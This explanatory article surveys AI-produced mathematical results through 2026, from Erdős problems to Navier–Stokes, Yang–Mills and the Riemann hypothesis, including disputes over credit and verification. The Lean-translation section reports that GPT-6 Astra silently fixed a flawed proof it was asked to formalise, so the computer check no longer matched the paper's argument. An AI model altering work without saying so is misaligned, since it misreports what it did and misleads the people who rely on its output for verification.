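Two months later, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, made a similar mistake. They thought that GPT-5.2 had solved Problem 333, and Barreto posted the proof on Christmas morning. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

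By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, certified the logic of the proof. Barreto and Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they made the problem sound easier than it was. Price also had a fresh copy of the model check each solution.

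Two teams at Google DeepMind tested AI on large numbers of Erdős problems and reported how many they had tried, which is especially useful because it lets readers count the failures as well as the successes. In January, one team reported using Gemini to go through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another team's agent solved 9 out of 353, or about 2.5%. AI could solve some open problems by then, but it failed on the great majority of those it tried.

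A more important success came that spring with Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years. According to Physics World, Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, and it found a solution. Price and Barreto then published a paper on the result with several accomplished mathematicians, including Terence Tao.

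Many of the problems that AI had solved were much easier than this one, and some people concluded that Erdős's problems were all trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. Bloom disagreed, and on 16 April he published a list of ten that mathematicians had studied intensively. AI solved one of them about a month later. In the autumn, AI still could not solve most of Erdős's hardest problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on 68 problems that Adamczewski and Bloom selected for interest and difficulty in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

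### The unit distance conjecture

If you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart? Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, while a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős asked in 1946 how quickly the maximum grows as n increases. His own best arrangement was a square grid with a carefully chosen spacing, so that many points that aren't neighbours are also one unit apart. It gives about

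n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3), which leaves a wide gap.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The model's proof did not give a value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed that δ could be 0.014.

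The construction extends Erdős's grid to more complicated number systems. In a simplified version of the proof by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, it works roughly as follows:

1. The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős's grid has many equal distances because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways.
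2. The proof replaces the Gaussian integers with the integers of a larger number system, called a number field. Each of these integers has d complex coordinates, so together they form a regular lattice in a space of higher dimension.
3. In a finer copy of this lattice, the proof finds many elements that have size exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of them to a lattice point moves it by exactly one unit in each coordinate.
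4. The proof takes the lattice points within a bounded region and keeps only one coordinate of each. This gives a set of points in the plane, and two points that differed by one of the special elements are still one unit apart.
5. It then repeats the construction for larger and larger d. There are at most Y^d points, and twice the number of unit-distance pairs is at least X^d. Because X and Y stay fixed and X is larger than Y, the exponent in the number of pairs stays above 1, close to log X / log Y or higher.

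The final step works only if the lattice does not become too sparse as d grows. Number theorists already knew how to build suitable number fields and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. The new idea was to apply fields with ever larger d to a problem about points in a plane.

OpenAI said that it had not trained the general-purpose model specifically for mathematics or directed it at this problem. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and did not say in its announcement how many the model failed to solve. Alon and eight colleagues, including the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers, say that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt and that people then improved the writing with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The nine mathematicians confirmed the result and simplified the proof, but they saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning,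 according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

The best human experts had tried to solve this problem and failed. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist at Princeton, thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. But most of them believed the conjecture and had tried to prove it. Those who looked for a counterexample had no sign that a different number field would help. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid, which is to choose one new field and take more and more points from it, gives the same bound as before. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered fields of increasing size, but found them too daunting to work with.

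Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thinks that the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one, but she adds that without the AI's proof they would have had no particular reason to look. If she is right, leading mathematicians could have matched the model's result, although they had not done so in 80 years. A later experiment suggests that the idea was not unique to OpenAI's model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in a many-agent system without internet access, independently reached the central structure of the construction. However, the people who ran the experiment already knew that the conjecture was false.

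Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". But he was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he expected a proof to need a major new idea. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not claim this had happened.

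### How mathematicians reused the idea

On 27 May, a week after OpenAI's announcement, four mathematicians used number fields of increasing size to disprove a version of another famous conjecture. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) concerns the sums and products of all pairs of numbers in a set. The set {1, 2, 3, …, n} has few different sums but many different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8, …} has few products but many sums. The conjecture is that for any large set of n numbers, at least one of these two counts must be close to n², in the sense that its exponent approaches 2 as n grows.

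Bloom and colleagues built arbitrarily large sets of real numbers for which both totals are at most n^(2−c), where c is a fixed number greater than zero. Their sketch of an explicit calculation gives c = 0.00000087, which is enough to disprove the conjecture for real numbers. The version for whole numbers remains open.

They say that OpenAI's result inspired them to try this approach again, but the main ideas of the new proof were human. They discussed early ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro, which also suggested one short lemma. This is good evidence that experts learned something from the unit distance proof that they could use elsewhere. In a footnote to its next set of results, OpenAI listed four further papers that built on the proof, including two in theoretical computer science.

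### Ten results from Astra

OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August, all from an internal version of Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists them:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A lower upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill space in high dimensions |
| Error-correcting codes | Exponentially better upper limits on the size of codes whose words must differ by a given amount |
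| Group theory | A proof that non-sofic groups exist |
| Operator algebras | A disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture |
| Circuit complexity | Higher lower limits on the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix |
| Quantum games | A proof that the chance of winning many copies of a two-player game at once falls exponentially |
| Lattice problems | A proof that even rough approximations to the closest vector problem are hard to compute |
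| Convex geometry | The largest volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior lattice point |
| Ramsey theory | A faster-growing lower limit for triangles in graphs with many colours, which settles Erdős Problem 183 |
| Extremal graph theory | Results on two conjectures, which settle Erdős Problems 146 and 180 |

OpenAI says that Astra generated the mathematical arguments using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. People used the same model to turn the arguments into papers, and the model then wrote Lean proofs. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, points out that a reader would have to check twelve main formal statements, instead of 249 pages, to confirm that the Lean proofs prove what the papers claim. At that stage, the files listed the proofs as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

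Outside experts soon objected to how OpenAI had presented the work. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the sphere-packing proof relied on an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written, but presented it as new. The key step in the proof about non-sofic groups, which simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Whether such groups exist had been a major question in the field. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

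OpenAI first said that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It later changed that wording and said it would update the paper. The criticism concerned credit and novelty and did not show that the theorems were false, but it matters for comparing AI with mathematicians because Astra had built on recent human progress that OpenAI's first description left out.

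The ten problems were also only some of those OpenAI tried. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. Willison noted at the time that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried. The list shows that Astra could make progress on important problems in several fields, but not how often it would succeed on a problem that someone else had picked.

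### The zeros of the zeta function

Nine days later, Anthropic announced a result related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on a certain vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

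The attempt began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over the next day and a half it coordinated about 60 subagents, which are copies of itself. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 looked for new ideas but found none that worked. Another 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". Anthropic says that similar encouragement helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another well-known problem. Barreto and Price had also found that a model did better when they kept it from being discouraged by a problem's reputation.

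Claude's proof combined recent work on the spacing of the zeros with a 2000 paper by the mathematician Enrico Bombieri. The proof used a quadratic form, which is a rule that assigns a number to each function in a certain space. The form is positive in directions produced by zeros on the line and negative in directions produced by zeros off it. Claude then bounded how many independent directions there must be, using averages that mathematicians could already calculate. According to Anthropic, the important step was to treat the whole space at once, with the positive and negative parts together.

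Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, checked the paper. Claude and another employee also produced a Lean proof, which passed the Comparator program. Anthropic thanked two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, for examining the paper on short notice, but did not quote a verdict from either. Goldston co-wrote some of the work the proof depends on. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic published a revised paper that added credit for earlier work by a mathematician named Aryan.

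The increase from 41.6% to 67.2% is large for a figure that mathematicians had raised only gradually. Anthropic did not expect the method to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros were on the line would not be enough, because 100% still allows exceptions if they are rare enough.

### How mathematicians rated the models

Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, wrote in mid-2026 that the best models were "at least as good as a solid and indefatigable PhD student" in his research area. In a day with GPT-5.5 Pro, he had done routine work that would previously have taken weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. His comparison puts the models well below the best experts in general ability, though they do routine work much faster than any human PhD student.

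Gowers twice worked for a long time on a problem that GPT 5.6 Pro then solved at the first try. He wrote that it felt as if someone had pulled the rug from under his feet. Both times, the model did better than one of the world's leading mathematicians on a problem he had chosen, which is stronger evidence than a success on a problem that few people had tried. But two cases are weak evidence of how often this would happen, and Gowers might have solved both problems with more time.

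Alon, who estimates he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped working on them after AI started to solve them because he no longer saw the point. Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's website who works in customer service, told Quanta Magazine that current AI was clearly better at mathematics than he was. He still thought he could simplify and generalize ChatGPT's proofs.

Other mathematicians emphasised that the models were uneven. Trefor Bazett said that they did far better in fields such as graph theory than in some others, and that they were not close to replacing human researchers. Epoch AI keeps a separate list of unsolved problems, sorted by importance, and in early August AI had yet to solve any in the top two categories. It also hadn't solved any of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, but that was before OpenAI's announcement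 about the Navier–Stokes equations in the autumn.

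## What did OpenAI's proofs of autumn 2026 establish?

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one Millennium Prize Problem, half a solution to another, and results on hundreds of less famous questions. Lean proofs give strong reason to believe the two best-known theorems, which are about the Navier–Stokes equations and Yang–Mills theory. More than half of the results in OpenAI's largest release had no Lean proof, and specialists found some of the papers almost impossible to read.

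### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, which relates force to acceleration, to fluids such as water and air. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate the motion in a small region. The viscosity term, ν∇²u, spreads it out again.

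In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. A flow that stops being smooth develops a singularity, in which its speed grows without limit within a finite time. Real fluids cannot move infinitely fast, so a singularity would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

The Clay Mathematics Institute made this a Millennium Prize Problem in 2000. Its official formulation contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them is enough:

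| | In infinite space | In a box that repeats in every direction |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, the flow always stays smooth | A | B |
| The flow can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed | C | D |

On 8 September OpenAI announced proofs of C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and develops a singularity under a smooth force, while its total energy stays finite.

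The prize problem allows an outside force, but not one that becomes infinite. You can choose any motion, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over the force, but if the speeds in that motion become infinite, the force usually will too. OpenAI's AI agents had to find a motion in which the speeds become infinite but the enormous terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. They found a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinks and stretches into a thin thread as it speeds up.

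The construction needs a very carefully designed force, and Unidivers' *Navier–Stokes* (2026) points out that it doesn't show that a glass of water or a cyclone could reach infinite speed. The construction still answers the prize problem as the Clay Institute wrote it. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes that statements A and B, which concern a fluid with no outside force, remained open after OpenAI's announcement.

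OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The Clay Institute recognises a solution only after a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 11 September it still listed the problem as unsolved.

### How the agents reached the proof

OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few other major ones. Some groups tried to prove A and B, and others C and D. About a hundred agents first found a singularity, without an outside force, in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The agents finished after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean proof.

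OpenAI credits the agents with the mathematics, but people decided which problem deserved most of the effort. The general approach also built on earlier human work. Benjamin Antieau, a mathematician at Northwestern University, said in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) that the agents were "following in the footsteps" of people who had worked on it for many years.

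Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge. He accused OpenAI of trying to publish before them and suspected it of using their data without permission, according to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*. OpenAI says that it began its work after hearing a rumour and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. But it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

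### Do the Lean proof and the paper match?

OpenAI published two proofs, one in a paper for people to read and one in Lean for a computer to check. The formal theorem in the Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, states that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

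A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that parts of the Lean proof use a different argument from the paper. They explain how this can happen with a school-level example. Take the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

The claim is true, because the left-hand side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The three mathematicians gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who looked only at the computer check might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

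They found two mismatches of this kind in the Navier–Stokes work. One concerns a step that solves an equation Nφ = F, where N measures how a function changes in one fixed direction. The solution φ is less smooth than F, and the question is by how much. To control the first m derivatives of φ, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean proof needs m + 5:

- Paper: size of φ up to m derivatives ≤ C × size of F up to m + 4 derivatives
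- Lean: size of φ up to m derivatives ≤ K × size of F up to m + 5 derivatives

The Lean result is therefore weaker. In the other case, which concerns the pressure near the edge of a large region, the paper and the Lean code prove different bounds by different methods.

Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker bound. But nobody has machine-checked the stronger bound, so a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere would have to verify the paper's argument by hand. Bastounis and colleagues say that the paper needs the same peer review as any other proof, but they do not claim that it contains an error.

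This happens because an AI system translating a proof revises its Lean code until the computer accepts it, and the computer does not compare the code's reasoning with the paper's. If a step in the paper is wrong, the system has to find another argument that the computer will accept. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical language. Their claim concerns all possible texts, so people can still compare one paper with its code, as the researchers did.

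Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

### Breakdown without an outside force

On 20 November, hours after releasing his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge published a Navier–Stokes proof with Buckmaster. They claim that a smooth flow can break down with no outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. It would disprove A if the flow is in infinite space, or B if it is in a repeating box. It would also prove C or D, respectively, because a force of zero is smooth.

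Globes reported that the pair rushed out an unfinished write-up because they feared others would publish first. Outside mathematicians had already run the computer check of the Riemann proof, but Globes described no such check of the new Navier–Stokes proof, which still needed thorough review. Until it gets that review, OpenAI's forced version is better supported.

### The release of 6 October

Four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts in a public repository. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

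OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. thezvi (2026) quotes the prompt's instruction that, even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". The main exceptions were a result about the zeta function, whose write-up was edited by people, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem.

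Outsiders cannot confirm how much help the model had. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model and reproduce its results.

OpenAI issued the first corrections a day after the release. It withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing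 Scientific American, says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

### How many problems did the model solve?

Press reports gave very different totals, mostly because they counted different things. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) counted each family as a solved problem, though some contain only partial progress. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* repeated OpenAI's September statement that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have Lean proofs of 300 main results.

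| Number | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | Long-standing problems that OpenAI said in September its model had resolved | Business Standard |
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model | Free Press Journal |
| 722 | Manuscripts in the October release | Free Press Journal |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after the three withdrawals | thezvi |
| 372 | Families of related results | Free Press Journal |
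| 300 | Main results with Lean proofs | Information Age |
| 90 | Problems from an outside list of the 500 most important open ones | thezvi |

The figure of 300 is consistent with Infobae's November report that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each manuscript has one main result, 300 of 722 is 42%. OpenAI estimated that it had published about half the results without full verification.

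The share of problems the model solved could be higher or lower than the roughly 9% obtained by dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems. One family may answer several problems, or only part of one. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems as well. Some of the unverified proofs may also be wrong, which would lower the rate.

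The 4,000 problems create even more uncertainty, because a success rate means little if nobody knows how hard the problems were. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point. Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would help to show how hard the problems were.

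Even with these doubts, the release is much stronger evidence than a handful of selected successes. Google DeepMind's search through Erdős problems in May produced nine solutions. By October OpenAI had 300 results with Lean proofs, mostly from one standard procedure. If the formal statements are right, luck on a few easy problems cannot explain these results.

### A strip without zeros

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians could already rule out zeros with a real part very close to 1, but the range they could exclude narrowed as the imaginary part grew. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, however large its imaginary part. Because the zeros between 0 and 1 are symmetrical about 1/2, there would also be none between 0 and 1/8.

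This would greatly improve estimates of how many primes there are. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below x, and the positions of the zeros limit its error. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the Riemann hypothesis limits the error to about x^(1/2), and the new result would limit it to x^(7/8). For primes below 10²⁴, those limits are about 10¹² and 10²¹. Anthropic's result in August concerned how many zeros are on the middle line and did not limit how far the others could be from it.

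thezvi quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as writing that a person who had proved the October result would have won an instant Fields Medal. International Business Times listed the result among the claims that mathematicians had not yet confirmed. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since provided separate support, because if every zero has a real part of 1/2, none can have a real part above 7/8. OpenAI's theorem would then be true, though OpenAI's proof of it could still contain a mistake.

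### The Unique Games Conjecture

Suppose you must give each point in a network one of k colours. Each link has a rule by which the colour at either end determines the colour at the other. If all the rules can be satisfied together, you can easily find a solution by trying each colour for one point and following the links.

The task becomes much harder when a colouring can satisfy almost all the rules but not all of them. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell whether some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules or every colouring breaks nearly all of them. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

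A proof of Khot's conjecture would show that many known approximation methods are as good as any fast method can be, assuming NP-hard problems have no fast solution. For example, suppose you want to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best known fast method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

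Leading experts had tried to prove the conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Aaronson accepted OpenAI's proof the day after its release, but International Business Times listed it among the results still awaiting confirmation.

### Faster matrix multiplication

Computers multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, for graphics, AI and many other uses. The school method needs about n³ multiplications for two tables with n rows and n columns. Since 1969, mathematicians have found methods that need fewer steps when the tables are large enough. They compare these methods by the exponent of n, which is 3 for the school method and cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries.

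A proof by OpenAI's model, if correct, reduces the exponent of matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. If you double the number of rows and columns, the school method takes eight times as long. The previous record method would take about 5.2 times as long, and the new one about 4.8 times. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the improvement to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which broke the world record by more than half a metre.

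The result does not yet make computers faster. An exponent describes what happens as the tables grow without limit, so a method with a lower exponent may still be slower for any table that fits on a real computer. According to one of the explanations thezvi collected, nobody had yet found a case where the new method was faster in practice. Strogatz praised the size of the improvement soon after the release, so his praise does not count as a check of the proof.

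### Needles and puzzles

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a question about how little area an infinitely thin needle needs to turn round. The area can be as small as you like, and a set that contains a needle of length one in every direction can have zero area. The conjecture is that such a set must still have the same dimension as the space around it, under a definition of dimension that allows fractions.

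Mathematicians had proved this for up to three dimensions. OpenAI's release of 6 October had included a proof for four dimensions, as Engadget reported, and the new proof covers any number of dimensions.

The second result disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns puzzles where you set each of n variables to "true" or "false" to satisfy a list of short conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods take cⁿ steps for some c smaller than 2, and the hypothesis is that there is a limit above 1 that c cannot go below. The disproof means that methods exist with c as close to 1 as you like, although the puzzles may still take far too long to solve when n is large.

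Computer scientists had long assumed the hypothesis was true and used it to argue that other problems had no fast solution. OpenAI said the disproof "re-opens questions" about those problems. The company published the model's output for both results so that experts could begin to interpret them. Neither result has yet received an outside verdict like the one the third received two weeks later.

### The existence half of Yang–Mills

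Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces of nature. Physicists trust it because its predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians want proof that it is consistent without simplifying approximations. That proof is the first half of the Millennium Prize Problem. The second half, the "mass gap", is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles.

OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first half, but it did not publish the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI had convened a committee of five outside physicists, which decided what to do with the proof. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied, according to Mint, and published the Lean code, which has about a million lines.

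The physicists had checked that the formal theorem matched the problem, which Lean cannot do. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Their verdict is therefore good evidence that the theorem is true, but other experts can't use it to judge whether the written proof is right or what they can learn from it.

The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, saw no obvious obstacle to Balaban's approach, but said it was very complicated. He believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If so, the model did something people could have done but didn't, because too few had the skill and time. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". He knows of no similar work to build on for the mass gap, and guessed that a solution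 was "pretty far off".

### Objections and OpenAI's replies

Many mathematicians objected to the way OpenAI published its work. Lee wrote that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts "AI slop". Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive and noticed that the papers he read had better citations of other people's work.

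Even finding the important results took time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, which would have left fewer errors for others to find. Sutherland expected most of the proofs to be right or repairable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

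Other critics worried about what mathematics would lose. Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed". On 11 September, he and 24 other Fields Medallists published a statement warning that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. More than 8,000 mathematicians had signed it by late November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI kraakt 372 wiskundeproblemen* (2026). The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. But Michael Douglas of Harvard University said that the October release had begun "a new era" for mathematics.

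OpenAI had set up an independent panel in September, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, after it claimed to have solved more than 100 problems without saying which. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose members reportedly include Witten and the Fields Medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. On 29 September the group recommended that AI companies:

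- publish results promptly and, where possible, through the usual academic channels
- disclose the name of the model, the prompts and the computing costs
- avoid using mathematical results to market their models

OpenAI followed some of this advice in October. It published the number of problems it had tried, estimates of the computing used, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. But it did not name the model and, according to Engadget, withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. Keeping the Yang–Mills proof private three weeks later was hard to reconcile with the advice to publish promptly. Neither OpenAI nor the committee had explained the delay by the time the physicists gave their verdict.

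In reply to complaints about errors, OpenAI said it welcomes peer review and will withdraw any manuscript that nobody can repair. It keeps earlier versions public when it makes corrections. It has promised clearer explanations, better citations, and money for workshops where mathematicians can study the results. It also said it was working to release the model that wrote the October manuscripts, but gave no date. A release would let other people test the model on problems they choose.

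## How was the Riemann hypothesis proved, and what was the machine's share?

Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks. By Alpöge's account, he chose the direction and Claude found decisive steps near the end. Independent checkers have thoroughly confirmed the proof, but nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed his account of who did what.

### What the hypothesis says

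Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. There are 25 primes below 100 and 78,498 below a million. A formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts about 78,627 below a million (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), which is only 129 too many. The Riemann hypothesis limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to about √x times a slowly growing factor.

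In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this error to the zeta function, which for large enough s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Riemann extended the zeta function to all complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which causes no difficulty. Every other zero adds a wave to the error in the count of primes up to x, and the height of the wave grows like x raised to the zero's real part. A single zero with a real part of 0.8 would eventually produce errors of about x^0.8. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of 1/2, which makes the primes as evenly spread as they can be.

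David Hilbert put the hypothesis on his list of problems for the twentieth century. He reportedly said that if he woke up after 500 years, he would first ask whether anyone had solved it (Xataka, *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann*). *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, 2026) surveys 165 years of attempts to solve it, from classical analysis to methods borrowed from geometry and physics. Mathematicians had also proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis was true.

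In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because "we're pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or that someone has to find an unknown connection between two existing areas.

### From 6 October to 16 November

After graduating from Harvard in 2014, Alpöge told a Turkish television channel that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He then earned a doctorate in mathematics at Princeton and won a prize for young mathematicians before joining Anthropic.

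On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean proof on his personal website, but no conventional paper. The note lists 20 dated steps. thezvi describes the first, on 6 October, as OpenAI's announcement of a "Stepanov determinant". The same day, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, including the one in which it claimed a strip without zeros. On 20 October Alpöge and Claude were still trying various methods, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The breakthrough came on 15 November, when they combined several of those methods. The last step, dated 16 November, is the generalised version of the hypothesis.

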